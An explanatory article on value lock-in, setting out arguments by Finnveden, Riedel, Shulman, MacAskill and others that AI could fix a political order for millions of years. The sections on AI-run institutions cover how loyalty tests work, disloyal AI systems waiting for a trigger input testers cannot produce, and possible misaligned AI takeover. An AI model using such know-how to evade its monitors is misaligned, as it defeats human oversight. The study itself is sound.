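# Value lock-in: how a single ruling power or a stable political order could fix the long-run future

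## What it means for a political order or its values to be locked in

Value lock-in is a hypothetical event after which the values of those who hold power in a civilisation stop changing, or change only within narrow limits, for an extremely long time. States have risen and fallen throughout recorded history, and moral outlooks have changed with them. Some philosophers and AI researchers think this turnover could end with a political order that lasts for millions of years, and that the values in force at its start would shape most of the future. That order could be a world government, a dictatorship, rule by AI systems or a lasting balance between rival powers. Writers disagree about whether lock-in is possible, how likely it is, and which outcome people should most fear or want. They also define the central terms differently.

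Most recent writing ties the possibility to artificial general intelligence, or AGI. *AGI and Lock-in* (2023), a report by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman for the research organisation Forethought, defines AGI as AI that can perform every task at least as well and as cheaply as any particular human. Alignment is the problem of making an AI system pursue the goals its makers or owners intend. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman regard it as unsolved, but suspect that enough time and effort would solve it. Technological maturity is the hypothetical point at which a civilisation has invented all major technologies, so that no new invention can upset the existing order.

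### Singletons

In *What is a Singleton?* (2005), the philosopher Nick Bostrom uses "singleton", the set-theory term for a set with one member, to mean a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. The agency's powers include preventing any internal or external threat to its existence and supremacy, and exerting effective control over the major features of its domain, such as taxation and the allocation of territory.

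Bostrom uses "agency" broadly. A singleton could be a democratic world republic, a world dictatorship, or a superintelligent machine so powerful that nobody could thwart its plans. He also gives two cases without a government. In one, every advanced culture comes to accept fundamentally the same values, and the cultures together form the agency. In the other, a self-enforcing moral code requires its followers to treat one another better than outsiders. Once enough people follow the code and can check who else does, outsiders gain by joining, and eventually everyone joins. Bostrom counts the result as a singleton if the code is prescriptive enough to coordinate behaviour worldwide.

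World government is therefore only one of many types of singleton, and a government of the whole Earth might not qualify, because it would have rivals if independent space colonies or alien civilisations were within reach. A singleton could contain a great variety of people pursuing their own ends, as a liberal democracy does, and a machine singleton might enforce a few background conditions so quietly that the inhabitants hardly noticed it. All types of singleton can solve global coordination problems, which is also Bostrom's main reason for wanting a good one.

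A singleton is not necessarily locked in. The definition requires one agency at the top, but it doesn't specify that agency's goals or require them to stay the same. An elected world republic, for example, could be a singleton and still reverse its policies every few years. Bostrom claims only that a singleton, once formed, might be perpetually stable.

### Three definitions of lock-in

Toby Ord's usage is the closest to ordinary speech. In *The precipice*, Ord (2020) writes that humanity loses its potential by "getting locked into a bad set of futures", and he sorts existential catastrophes by what the future holds: no humans, no civilisation, or a civilisation that survives in a terrible form. He speaks of lock-in when key aspects of a civilisation's future become almost impossible to change. This includes the case of a population that hates its regime but can no longer remove it.

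Ord's test fits less well where somebody does have the power to change the order. William MacAskill, in Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), objects that definitions based on the impossibility of escape leave out some of the central cases. Suppose a group of rulers could remake their society tomorrow, and nothing stops them from changing their minds, but they never will. Change is possible in that society, but that makes no practical difference to the people living under those rulers. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman have a related worry that Ord's test is awkward to apply to beings designed to dislike certain changes, because it requires deciding whose abilities count and what options they have. If an AI system guards a constitution and has the power to amend it, but also has a built-in aversion to doing so, it is unclear whether to call amendment possible.

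Their own definition uses probability instead of ability. A feature of the long-run future is locked in at a given time if there was notable uncertainty about it before then and far fewer outcomes have a non-trivial probability afterwards. These probabilities are the forecasts of a hyper-informed observer who has watched millions of similar civilisations but still treats things like the weather as random. An ordinary person can be unsure what that observer would forecast, and can express that doubt by saying "this institution is 50% likely to be very stable".

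Immovable rulers now count as cases of lock-in, as do events that leave no ruler in place. The paper's examples of such events include human extinction and a wave of colonists leaving in many directions. This dispersal locks in the absence of a singleton, because nobody can ever again coordinate the whole civilization.

Global value lock-in is the kind of lock-in that most concerns the three authors. It occurs when powerful actors, who might previously have ended up with any of many different values, all hold values from a much smaller set and are very unlikely to adopt any from outside it. There may be one powerful actor or several. The condition need not be permanent, but it must last for at least millions of years and substantially affect how valuable the long-run future is. For example, a lock-in that ended when humanity's descendants met aliens after a billion years would qualify.

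An acknowledged weakness of this definition is that it does not distinguish a rash decision to impose one person's current best guess on everybody from the settled view of a society that is still willing to change its mind but has reflected for so long that it is unlikely to, because the uncertainty is gone in both cases. MacAskill, who calls this the best definition he knows, adds that "notable" uncertainty and a "significant" reduction have no sharp boundary, so there is no clear line between lock-in and weaker kinds of influence.

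He prefers a concept he calls persistent path-dependence. An effect has this property if it could easily not have occurred, can be expected to last for a meaningful fraction of civilisation's lifespan, and changes the expected value of civilisation even in the very distant future. The first condition excludes effects that would have occurred however history went. The last excludes trivial effects, such as a calendar that everyone still used in a million years, which would be contingent and very durable but would make the future no better or worse.

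MacAskill considers a world in which either the United States or China becomes the global hegemon after somebody builds aligned superintelligence. Under either power, the system of government might later change dramatically. MacAskill requires only that which country won could still affect how good the far future is likely to be.

Some AI researchers use "lock-in" for a smaller phenomenon. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (2025) defines it as the irreversible entrenchment of a belief, and models it with *N* agents, human and artificial, who update on one another's opinions. The outcome depends on (*N* − 1)λ₁λ₂, where the two lambdas measure how much the humans and the AI systems trust each other. Simulated groups converged on the truth when this value was 0.9, but when it was 1.1, all 15 groups settled on a false value. No one in the model rules anyone else or wants that result; mutual deference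 is enough to produce it. A society could entrench a false belief this way and still replace its rulers and its moral code, so this kind of lock-in differs from global value lock-in.

### What can stay fixed

Anyone who claims that something is locked in also has to specify what stays the same, because a person in power, a regime, a rule and a set of values can last for very different lengths of time.

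The office of emperor in China lasted for two millennia, far longer than any emperor's reign. *Here today, gone tomorrow?*, by Haywood, Khmaladze and Brownrigg, examines the succession from 221 BCE to 1911 CE and finds that half of all reigns ended within ten years. The chance of a reign ending was the same however long the emperor had already ruled.

A rule can be narrower than a regime and can outlive it. *AGI and Lock-in* gives the example of a permanent ban on certain weapons of mass destruction, which would leave nearly everything else in politics open. Values can also pass from one regime to the next, or spread as the state that upholds them grows. MacAskill speculates that the founders of the United States may turn out to have achieved something like this. Their liberal values have lasted for over 250 years in modified but recognisable form, and would last far longer if the country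 won a race to superintelligence and AI systems then enforced institutions based on those values. He thinks the persistence of values matters much more than the survival of any individual or government.

A political order can lock in the rules for how its values may change. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman describe an institution that is stable against everything except a few endorsed sources of change, such as democratic voting or moral reflection. The laws and aims of such a society might change every century while the method of revising them stayed the same. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman consider this plausibly good, but note that it might require some of the same procedures that would lock in a specific creed.

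### Five pictures of the future

Whether early events can permanently fix anything depends on what the long run is like, and *AGI and Lock-in* opens with five competing views of it.

| Picture | What happens | The long-run future, seen from today |
|---|---|---|
| Extinction | Humanity almost certainly dies out within a million years | Already settled |
| Evolution | Life spreads through the stars under Darwinian pressure and rapidly evolves towards maximal reproductive fitness | Already settled |
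| Moral convergence | Reflection reliably leads intelligent beings to one "higher" goal, such as the happiness of all creatures | Already settled |
| Permanent unpredictability | At no point can anyone predict what intelligent beings will choose to do over the next thousand years | Open, and open for ever |
| Contingent stability | Many features of society can become stable for millions or trillions of years, in many different shapes, and early events decide which | Open now, but it could close fairly soon |

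The report mostly defends the claim that contingent stability is feasible. It accepts that the world might still tend strongly towards one of the other endings even if very stable institutions are possible. According to the report, one could reasonably argue that extinction, evolution or moral convergence is the probable outcome, but permanent unpredictability is unlikely.

Under these definitions, everyone can come to hold the same values without lock-in. If moral convergence is right, this will eventually happen, and Bostrom would call the result a singleton. But the outcome would never have been in much doubt, so there is no moment of lock-in and, by MacAskill's test, no path-dependence.

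Holden Karnofsky, in *Weak point in "most important century"* (2021), divides the future after advanced AI into three categories that overlap with these five. In "full discretionary lock-in", a government or coalition fixes whatever properties of its society it chooses, which is contingent stability with somebody in charge. "Predictable competitive dynamics" resembles the evolutionary picture, with military rivalry filling the galaxy with the most ambitious and aggressive beings. The third category, "true dynamism", looks like permanent unpredictability, but people might have to preserve it deliberately, with measures that block the other two outcomes and enforce some diversity or even randomness, so this open future would itself depend on something durable. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman similarly observe that if the world ever reaches a condition in which all stable states are permanently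 very unlikely, some minimal stabilisation has already happened.

The term "lock-in" can describe a good or bad outcome. Karnofsky finds lock-in scary by default but can imagine good versions, such as a lock-in of human rights protections.

### The arithmetic of duration

A million years is far outside political experience, but a simple calculation shows how stable an order would have to be to last that long. Suppose an order has the same chance, *h*, of collapsing each year. Its chance of lasting *T* years is then (1 − *h*)^*T*. For even odds of lasting *T* years, *h* must be about 0.69 divided by *T*.

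| Yearly chance of collapse | Half of such orders have collapsed after | Chance of lasting 1,000 years | Chance of lasting 1,000,000 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 69 years | 4 in 100,000 | Effectively nil |
| 1 in 220 | 152 years | 1 in 100 | Effectively nil |
| 1 in 10,000 | 6,900 years | 90% | Effectively nil |
| 1 in 1.4 million | 1 million years | 99.9% | 50% |
| 1 in 10 million | 6.9 million years | 99.99% | 90% |

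The yearly risk of 1 in 220 comes from Arbesman (2011), which studied the lifetimes of 41 empires between 3000 BCE and 600 CE. The lifetimes fitted an exponential curve, the pattern a constant yearly risk produces, with a mean of about 220 years. To have even odds of lasting a million years, an order would need a yearly risk some 6,500 times lower than those empires had. An order with a yearly risk of 1 in 10,000 would be exceptionally stable by historical standards and very likely to last a millennium, but would have no realistic prospect of lasting a million years.

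Assuming that *h* stays constant simplifies the model. Arbesman found that two more flexible curves fitted his empires slightly better, but kept the exponential because it needs only one parameter. *The vulnerability of aging states*, by Marten Scheffer and colleagues (2023), reports that a premodern state's risk of ending rises over its first 200 years and then levels off, which allows some states to persist for millennia. The sample is much larger than Arbesman's, with 324 states over five millennia according to Washington State University, where one of the co-authors works. Even after the risk levels off, however, some chance of ending remains each year, and a state that faces a fixed yearly risk indefinitely will eventually end.

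The long-run odds are quite different if the risk of collapse keeps falling. If an order starts with a 1% chance of collapse each year, a higher risk than Arbesman's empires faced, and that chance halves every fifty years, its odds of surviving are about 60% for the first half-century, 78% for the second, 88% for the third, and so on. The product of these odds approaches 37% rather than zero, so the order has about a 37% chance of never collapsing. Arguments that AI could hold a society in place for millions of years are in effect arguments that it could lower *h* and keep it low.

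The same arithmetic applies to entering a stable state. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman reason that if a society has some fixed chance of entering one each year, it should be expected to do so eventually. With a yearly chance of 1 in 10,000, the probability is 63% after 10,000 years and above 99.9% after 100,000. This holds only if the yearly chance does not shrink over time, and a society that took lasting precautions against lock-in would be trying to reduce it.

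## The case that AI could keep an order fixed for millions of years

An order would need a far lower yearly risk of collapse than ancient empires had to have even odds of lasting a million years. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman argue that AGI would make such an order technically possible. Their report, first released in October 2022 and re-released by Forethought a year later, grew partly out of an unfinished report by Riedel. In *Value lock-in notes*, Riedel (2021) had already argued that a stable, goal-directed AGI, if one existed, could fix its own goals permanently, and that those goals could then largely determine how the world develops. The later report gives reasons to think people could build such a system and explains how an institution made of such systems might defend itself.

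The argument has three steps. AGI would let people store detailed specifications of their values indefinitely without loss. With enough investment, they could then build an institution out of AI systems that faithfully pursued those values. If most of the world's economic and military powers agreed to set up such an institution and gave it the means to defend itself, it could last for at least millions of years, and perhaps trillions.

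The report argues that each step is feasible, but doesn't predict that anyone will take it. It allows that almost nobody may want an institution whose goals they could not later change. It also doesn't claim that such an institution would be possible as soon as AGI arrives, because AI with suitably stable goals could take longer to develop. No step requires superintelligence, since human-level AI is enough.

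### Storing values without loss

Writing preserves values poorly. Nobody can find out what the Bible's writers would have thought about a moral problem that a new technology creates, because they didn't record enough of their views. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman think that a future institution could store whole minds instead. One way is whole-brain emulation, in which a computer runs a detailed copy of a particular person's brain. Another is to build an AI system that spends a long time with the institution's founders, discusses how their principles apply to many difficult cases, and keeps a huge record of what they said and did. Later generations could ask such a mind new questions. It might hold a religious creed, a commitment to democratic decisions, or an instruction to do whatever a certain group of people would have wanted. A few values are poorly suited to this method, such as a principled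 objection to locking anything in.

A stored mind is a long string of ones and zeros, and over millions of years radiation and wear would flip some of them. The simplest protection is to keep several copies of each bit and go by the majority. Suppose each copy fails independently with probability 1%. A majority of three is wrong only if at least two copies fail, and the chance of that is

3 × 0.01² × 0.99 + 0.01³ ≈ 0.0003,

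or about 3 in 10,000. A majority of nine is wrong only if at least five fail.

| Copies of each bit | Failures needed for a wrong majority | Chance of a wrong majority |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 in 100 |
| 3 | 2 | 3 in 10,000 |
| 5 | 3 | 1 in 100,000 |
| 7 | 4 | 1 in 3 million |
| 9 | 5 | 1 in 80 million |

Extreme reliability can require few resources, because each additional pair of copies uses the same amount as the last pair and cuts the risk by a factor of about 30.

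The copies also need regular repair, since otherwise more and more of them would fail until the majority was wrong. In an online comment about the report, Finnveden estimated what it would take to keep a petabyte of data (a million gigabytes) intact for a billion years. He assumed an error rate typical of ordinary computer memory, about 1.5 in 100 billion per bit per day, and a machine that resets every bit to the majority of its copies once a day. Five copies of each bit would be enough, with about a 1 in 10,000 chance of losing even one bit over the whole period. With three copies, about two million errors would go uncorrected.

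Finnveden then allowed for accidents that destroy a whole data centre. If five sites each had a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing on any given day, and the institution replaced a failed site within a day, the chance that at least one site was always working would be 99.96%. Keeping five copies at each of five sites would take 25 times the original storage. That would be a heavy burden for all of a civilisation's data, but not for a few crucial files, such as the minds of the main decision-makers. The scheme requires a working civilisation to supply electricity and replace old hardware. A disk left untouched for a billion years would decay, however well its contents were encoded.

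Engineers already have more efficient ways to protect data than plain repetition. According to the noisy-channel coding theorem, a basic result in information theory, a long enough message can be stored with an arbitrarily small chance of error using a fixed proportion of extra storage. Computations need protection too, because a mind has to be run as well as stored. An institution could split a computation into parts, run each part on several machines, and pass on the most common result. The number of machines needed per operation grows only with the logarithm of the number of operations, so it doubles when a trillion operations become a trillion trillion.

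These methods work for digital information, where a signal that reads 0.98 must have been a 1, so a machine can restore it exactly. Nearly all present AI systems are digital, and the authors know of no good reason why AGI couldn't be digital too.

The methods also require copies to fail independently, because otherwise the chance that five particular copies all fail is not simply 0.01 to the fifth power. If all nine copies are in one building, and there is a 1 in 1,000 chance of a fire that destroys everything in it, the chance of losing the bit is about 1 in 1,000 instead of 1 in 80 million. Adding another hundred copies in the same building wouldn't help. Keeping copies at distant sites restores independence against fires and earthquakes, but it gives much less protection against a world war or an enemy who attacks every site on the same day. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman therefore conclude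 only that nothing short of a worldwide catastrophe or deliberate action could wipe out the stored values.

### An institution run by AI

A perfect record of a creed has no effect unless someone acts on it. Human officials have ambitions, families and opinions of their own, so a regime that relies on them can lose their support. With AGI, an institution could give every task necessary for its survival to AI systems. Researchers who make this case think such systems could eventually be more dependable than people, because designers could give them a single overriding goal, test them in thousands of simulated crises, and perhaps inspect their reasoning directly.

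The AI systems would not have to be infallible. In the report's sense, an AI system is aligned with an institution if it is good at achieving the institution's goals and any failures are honest mistakes. Honest mistakes rarely hit an organisation's weakest point, and an institution with spare copies of everything can recover from most of them. A system trying to bring down the institution would be far more dangerous, because it could search for the one sequence of actions that defeats all the safeguards.

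Nobody yet knows how to align AGI reliably, but Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman argue that lock-in requires solving only a relatively simple version of the problem. The institution could use human-level AI, so it wouldn't have to control systems much more intelligent than its staff. Its systems also wouldn't need exactly the same values as the founders. Someone who expects many generations of human successors, each a little different from the last, might prefer to hand power once to an AI system that mostly agrees with them.

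Their other reason concerns competition. A developer in a race may have to release a system it doesn't fully understand to avoid losing to a faster rival. The report's central case is a "dominant institution", which has uncontested military and economic superiority and aims to keep it. It could forbid others to use unaligned AI, and could then use slow and wasteful methods itself, such as spending years studying how a single system works.

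This reason is weaker than it looks because it assumes that the institution is already dominant. If a group needs powerful AI to become dominant, it has to align that AI under competitive pressure, and any hidden disloyalty would be present from the start. An institution faces the easier problem only if it became dominant without relying on badly aligned systems, or if it still has a trustworthy way to inspect and replace them.

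Emulations of loyal people would avoid part of the difficulty, since they would start with human values. But they would also have human weaknesses. Two copies of the same person might come into conflict as each pursued their own happiness, and both could change their minds as people do. The authors therefore expect purpose-built AI to offer more control. They also expect it to arrive earlier.

### Limiting drift

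Value drift is a change in the goals of a person, an AI system or an institution that its earlier self would not have endorsed. Error correction can't prevent it. A computer may store every bit and carry out every instruction correctly and still end up with different goals because of something it has learned.

People's goals shift with hunger, age, social pressure and argument. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman suspect that these tendencies exist because they were useful to our ancestors, and that developers who understood how training shapes an AI system's goals could leave most of them out. But an AI system that acts in the world has to keep learning, which could change its goals unless they were stored separately from what it learns. That separation may not be possible, because human values seem to be spread across many habits, intuitions and patterns of thought, and AGI may turn out the same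 way. Goals that refer to other concepts are also a difficulty, since a system whose purpose is to protect "citizens" could change its behaviour a great deal if it changed its view on whether emulated people are citizens.

The authors admit that they can't rule out drift in individual systems, so they propose building an institution that remains stable even if some of its members drift. Experiments on present AI systems give some evidence of how common such drift is.

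Resetting is the most important tool for keeping an AI's outlook from changing. An institution could store an original AI judge and start a fresh copy for each difficult question. The copy would learn only what it needed for the case and give its verdict, so it would never accumulate centuries of experience that might change its outlook. The institution could also reset AI systems with routine jobs to a well-tested state every day or hour.

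Some work takes longer than that. A researcher may need months of continuous thought to make a discovery, during which it might develop unwelcome ideas. The report suggests pairing the researcher with supervisors that are copies of the same system but have spent much less time on the subject. The supervisors would have to approve each new insight or design before anyone used it. They might not be able to judge every step, but they could block anything that looked catastrophic.

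Someone must also decide what the institution's values require in a new situation. The authors favour a central group of interpreters, at least for complicated values. Other systems would then only need to predict fairly accurately what the interpreters would say, and be motivated to follow it and to ask when in doubt. If every region kept its own version of the values, small differences could grow into conflicts. Centralisation creates a single point of failure, though using several independent interpreters could partly offset this. It also works less well between stars, where a question might take years to reach the centre.

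Interpreters who learn new facts should sometimes reach new conclusions, so the institution needs a way to tell drift from a reasonable response to the evidence. The clearest sign of drift is a conclusion that plainly contradicts the original principles. It is also suspicious if a less-informed copy of the same system hears a fair summary and is sure that the better-informed copy has broken a rule it never wanted broken. The summary must be fair because a selective one can make a good decision sound terrible. Another possible sign is that copies reach different verdicts depending on the order in which they heard the arguments, even though they agree that the order should not matter.

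Testers could also check an AI system's loyalty continuously, by placing it in simulated emergencies or holding thousands of separate conversations with copies of it. A disloyal system might still behave well until it received a signal that the testers could not produce, such as the prime factors of some enormous number, which are very hard to find but easy to check. The report suggests that supervisors could take over whenever such an unprecedented input appeared, and that tools for reading the system's internal computations might reveal its plan in advance.

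Such tools were primitive when the report appeared. It mentions a team at OpenAI that worked out a small part of a neural network in detail, and uses rough numbers to estimate what it would take to do the same for a whole human-level system. If such a system needed 50 days to understand 50,000 of its own parameters, analysing all of them would cost within a factor of a few hundred of the cost of training it, and possibly less. A wealthy institution could pay that. But the estimate assumes that understanding the parts is enough to understand the whole, and the report acknowledges significant uncertainty about how readable AGI will be.

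The last safeguard is again majority voting, now among AI minds. If each of nine AI judges has an independent 1% chance of reaching a corrupted verdict, the majority will be wrong about once in 80 million cases, just as with the bits. But copies of a single mind share the same training and blind spots, so their errors are not independent. For example, a society might tell its AI judges to preserve democracy, and the judges might then encounter a subtle but mistaken argument that an accurate forecast of how people would vote is as good as an election. If each judge has a 60% chance of accepting the argument, a majority of nine will accept it 73% of the time, and a majority of 101 about 98% of the time. Whenever each judge is more likely than not to accept a mistaken argument, adding judges makes a wrong verdict more likely.

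Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman claim only that voting removes drift that is effectively random. To catch errors that all the copies share, they would give different copies different summaries of the case and let them argue. This would expose some mistakes, but not one that every copy makes no matter how the case is presented. Their argument is therefore much stronger for storage, where failures mostly have physical, local causes, than for reasoning, where copying reproduces the flaw.

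Many of these procedures would be monstrous if an institution used them on human minds, and they might also harm AI systems that can suffer. The paper leaves that question mostly open. It has little bearing on whether the procedures would work, because the possibility of harm would not stop an unscrupulous ruler from using them.

### Stopping philosophy or technology

An institution that still feared drift could try to avoid the ideas that cause it, which could preserve even a creed that would not withstand examination. If a certain argument reliably unsettled its judges, it could train weak AI systems to recognise the argument and keep everyone else away from it. When a dilemma seemed too dangerous to think through, it could choose an option that was clearly not catastrophic. In the extreme, it could halt all philosophical enquiry that might plausibly change anyone's values.

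The more drastic option is to stop technological and social change altogether. Old principles would then never have to cover new situations, and the AI systems would have very little to learn. This makes the case for stability over millions of years much stronger, because repeating what already works is easier than learning without drift.

Stopping technological or philosophical progress to keep an order stable could do great harm. A society that stopped technological progress too early might never be able to leave Earth, and would end when the planet became uninhabitable. One that stopped philosophy could never discover that its founders had made a mistake, even about how to achieve their own aims. It would also be hard to stop philosophy while technology advanced, because using a new technology well often requires answers to philosophical questions. An institution that wanted to keep its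 creed stable and continue to grow would have to decide which questions its engineers could safely ask.

The feasibility claim is limited because a method counts as feasible even if it preserves a creed by giving up nearly everything the creed's supporters hoped to achieve. Rulers who care only about staying in power might accept that, but people who want to fill the galaxy with happy beings would have much more reason to refuse.

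Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman point out another limit to the claim that many different value systems could be made stable. If moral convergence is right, institutions that kept thinking about philosophy would all end up behaving in much the same way, so the claim would hold only for institutions that refused to think about it.

### Disasters, rebels and aliens

An outside threat could still destroy an institution that stayed loyal to its goals. Natural disasters are the easiest such threat to deal with. A local disaster cannot destroy an organisation that has spare copies of its data, machines and AI systems all over the planet. Global disasters are rare, and according to the report they threaten human civilisation mainly by throwing up enough dust to block the Sun for a few years. An AI civilisation with other sources of energy could keep running until the dust cleared. The expanding Sun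 will make life on Earth impossible in a few billion years, so the institution would have to move elsewhere before then.

Rebels have brought down many states, often because soldiers or police refused to defend the government. If AI systems did the work of soldiers and police, a general strike would achieve nothing, and opponents would have to defeat the ruling institution by force. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman think the institution could prevent this, but it would have to stop anyone from acquiring weapons of mass destruction or a rival army, and stop unauthorised groups from leaving to build up their strength in parts of space it didn't yet govern. Once it occupied all the accessible territory, it would no longer need the second precaution.

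An institution that relied on loyal AI systems would probably not need to control what people believed. Authoritarian governments censor because they depend on people who might change their minds, and this institution wouldn't depend on people in that way. The paper gives two exceptions. Some AI systems might be stable only as long as they never encountered certain ideas, and the institution would then have to keep those ideas from spreading. The institution might also depend on a less capable but more stable kind of AI, and so have to stop others from building anything better.

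They are least sure about cybersecurity. A highly centralised world might be vulnerable to a single hack that would do only limited damage in a decentralised one. This is especially serious for their argument because copying only protects against failure if the copies don't fail together, and identical software can have identical flaws.

Three things could end even a perfectly loyal and dominant institution. One is an alien civilisation, which might already be more powerful at first contact. The institution might survive the meeting if territory is much easier to hold than to take. Models the report cites suggest that such a meeting is probably billions of years away, even on assumptions favourable to alien life. After about 150 billion years, the expansion of space will have put all but a few dozen of the nearest galaxies out of reach, and an institution that controlled its own cluster of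 galaxies would never meet an outsider again. Another threat is that usable energy will eventually run out, which follows from the second law of thermodynamics. The third is a physical event that affects the whole universe, such as a "Big Rip" in which accelerating expansion tears all matter apart, though standard cosmology doesn't predict one.

### What it would cost to watch everyone

Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman argue that an institution could in principle prevent rebellion by assigning one loyal AI system to watch each person all the time. They regard this as far more than necessary, but it gives an upper limit, which anyone can check, on how much surveillance would be needed.

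In 2022, renting eight Nvidia A100 chips cost about $10 an hour. Together the chips could perform between 10¹⁵ and 10¹⁶ operations a second, which the authors think is probably as much as a human brain performs, or more. A watcher for each of 8 billion people, for all 8,760 hours of the year, would cost

8 billion × 8,760 × $10 ≈ $700 trillion a year.

World output in 2022 was about $100 trillion, so total surveillance would have cost seven times that. Prices have since fallen. In 2025, an Nvidia H100, a later chip that performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second, rented for very roughly $2 to $3 an hour. If each watcher needed only one H100, total surveillance would cost between $140 trillion and $210 trillion a year, still more than world output of roughly $120 trillion.

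If the price of computation fell a thousandfold from its 2022 level, the cost would be $0.7 trillion, or about 0.6% of present world output. The report cites estimates that this price has historically fallen by a factor of between 6 and 300 per decade. A thousandfold fall would take about 12 years at the fastest of those rates and about 39 years at the slowest. Physical limits on current chip designs could slow the decline, while AGI could speed it up and make the world much richer.

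Electricity is an obstacle that rental prices don't fully reflect. Eight A100s draw about 3 kilowatts, so 8 billion sets of them would need around 25 terawatts, some seven times the world's average electricity generation. The chips would have to become far more efficient as well as cheaper, or the energy supply would have to grow enormously. Either is possible over decades, but a government could not simply buy universal surveillance by human-level AI today.

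A government could monitor people more cheaply by having each watcher check a thousand people in turn, which would save as much as a thousandfold fall in price. It could also use simple programs to look for unusual purchases or movements and reserve the human-level watchers for suspicious cases. If it only needed to stop people from building armies, terrible weapons and spacecraft, it would not need to watch most people's private lives.

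However, the calculation covers only people. The authors think watching humans would take up only a small part of the economy because they expect AI systems to greatly outnumber them. If many of those AI systems were not reliably loyal, they would need watching too. Giving each of them an equally capable watcher would use up half of all AI capacity. A watcher might also fail to understand what a much more capable system was doing, so the institution would have to keep its own AI at the frontier or ban anything more advanced. Surveillance is feasible in the report's scenario mainly because the great majority of AI systems are already loyal to the institution.

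### How confident the authors are

Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman call the first and third steps of their argument solid and the second somewhat less certain. They know of no specific credible objection to complete stability of goals, but they have no argument that identifies and rules out every possible source of drift. Overall, they think it more likely than not that an institution could practically eliminate the internal sources of drift it wanted to.

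They are most confident that an order could last in a civilisation that stays on Earth for millions of years, because such a civilisation could stagnate completely. Lasting billions or trillions of years is harder, because the civilisation would have to develop space travel, which rules out stopping technology at today's level, and it might meet aliens. The universe is also only about 13 billion years old, and physicists have studied it for a few hundred years, so nobody can be very sure what will happen in the next trillion. Leaving aliens aside, they still think a trillion-year order is more likely than not to be possible, and they say their arguments fairly robustly support a probability of at least 20%. These estimates cover only whether such an order could exist, not whether anyone will create one.

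The institution wouldn't need this degree of stability at the start. A dominant group might first secure itself for a few decades, use the time to improve its AI systems, and then secure itself for a few centuries. It could spread the expense over a long period and learn from experience how to make AI more stable. It could even begin before it had decided which values to preserve, and settle on them gradually. The yearly risk of collapse could keep falling as a result. It would be highest in the first few decades, when the institution would have to rely on the least mature technology.

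The argument depends mainly on two premises. The first is that people can build AI systems that stay loyal, or at least whose disloyalty other AI systems can reliably detect. The second is that a single institution becomes dominant. The third step of the argument explains how such an institution could stay dominant, but leaves open how it would become so. A large majority of the world's powers might agree to create it, or one actor might overtake the rest. The detailed argument for feasibility concerns a dominant institution, but Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman suggest that values could also stabilise without one if technology had matured, people no longer died of old age, AI took few resources to align with any goal, and no goal gave its holders a competitive advantage.

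If the premise about alignment is false, and people keep building more numerous and more capable AI systems without learning to align them, the authors think misaligned AI is more likely to end up ruling the world than ordinary human politics is to continue. They say people could avoid this by agreeing not to build or deploy such systems. They do not discuss whether an order run by misaligned AI would be stable. Its rulers would also face the problem of drift, and they might be no better than humans at passing on their goals to later systems.

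## The case that the long-run order will be settled this century

Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman argue that AI could hold an order in place, but leave open whether anyone will use it that way. MacAskill goes further in Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence*, arguing that events fairly likely to happen within our lifetimes will permanently affect how good the future is. He is responding to the common objection that the effects of any attempt to improve the distant future eventually "wash out" as later events swamp them. People who raise this objection often exempt human extinction, because it is permanent, and conclude that preventing it matters far more than making the future better.

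MacAskill estimates that the expected variance in the value of the future, a measure of how widely the possible outcomes are spread, will fall by about a third this century. A forecaster in 2100, who knows how this century went, should on average face a variance only two-thirds as large as a forecaster faces today. That would be true if there were a one-in-three chance that this century settles everything and it otherwise settles nothing. It would also be true if this century were certain to settle part of what matters and leave the rest open. MacAskill attributes most of the fall to causes other than extinction or AI takeover. He doesn't derive the number from a model, and he says he is not confident that the events he describes will occur, so it is best read as an informed guess.

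MacAskill also thinks extinction is less of a special case than the objection assumes. If humans died out but most other mammals survived, he thinks the odds are better than even that another species would eventually build a civilisation. Even if none did, he puts the chance that aliens would settle this part of the universe at about 50%. Extinction would then mainly change who lives here. A misaligned AI that killed everyone would probably go on to build a civilisation too, so anyone who thinks AI takeover is bad for the far future has to judge one civilisation worse than another. MacAskill sees no strong reason to trust that judgement while refusing to compare a future under American hegemony with one under Chinese hegemony. A critic could reply that futures run by humans are much more like one another than like any future run by AI. MacAskill answers that human futures probably also vary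 dramatically in value.

### Routes that need no AI-run constitution

Past upheaval doesn't guarantee that upheaval will continue. MacAskill compares history to a game of roulette, in which the ball moves unpredictably but always settles in one slot. Past rulers could not fix the future because they died, could not choose their successors' values, and faced events they had not planned for. AI systems that enforced a constitution could overcome all three limits, and other technologies could remove them individually.

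The first limit is death. MacAskill imagines that in the 1950s Stalin could have uploaded his mind to a computer, or trained an AGI to imitate his personality very closely. Stalin could then have lived indefinitely and filled the Politburo, the police and the army with copies of himself. MacAskill thinks such a regime could last for ever without outside interference. Stalin actually died in 1953, and his successor Nikita Khrushchev denounced him three years later. Medicine that stopped ageing could also keep a ruler in power, though it would not supply loyal copies.

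The economist Robin Hanson doubts that immortality would lock in values. In *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, a review of MacAskill's 2022 book *What We Owe the Future*, he points out that people change their values during their lives. Firms, cities and nations have no fixed lifespan, yet their values often change greatly. A copied Stalin would therefore need some way to keep his values constant, and copies in charge of different ministries might become rivals. Resetting the copies frequently, as Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman propose for AI judges, might solve both problems, but only if Stalin agreed to have his own memories erased.

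Rulers who accepted death could still design successors who shared their values. MacAskill expects most beings created after AGI to be AI systems, whose makers can choose their preferences, and parents might eventually be able to do the same for their children. A dictator with this power would not need to watch anyone, because the citizens would sincerely support the regime. A free society could lock in its values in the same way without meaning to. The physicist Max Planck suggested science advances as older scientists die and younger ones with better views replace them. If moral progress works like this, it depends on new people growing up without too much pressure to agree with their elders, and it could stop once each generation designed the next.

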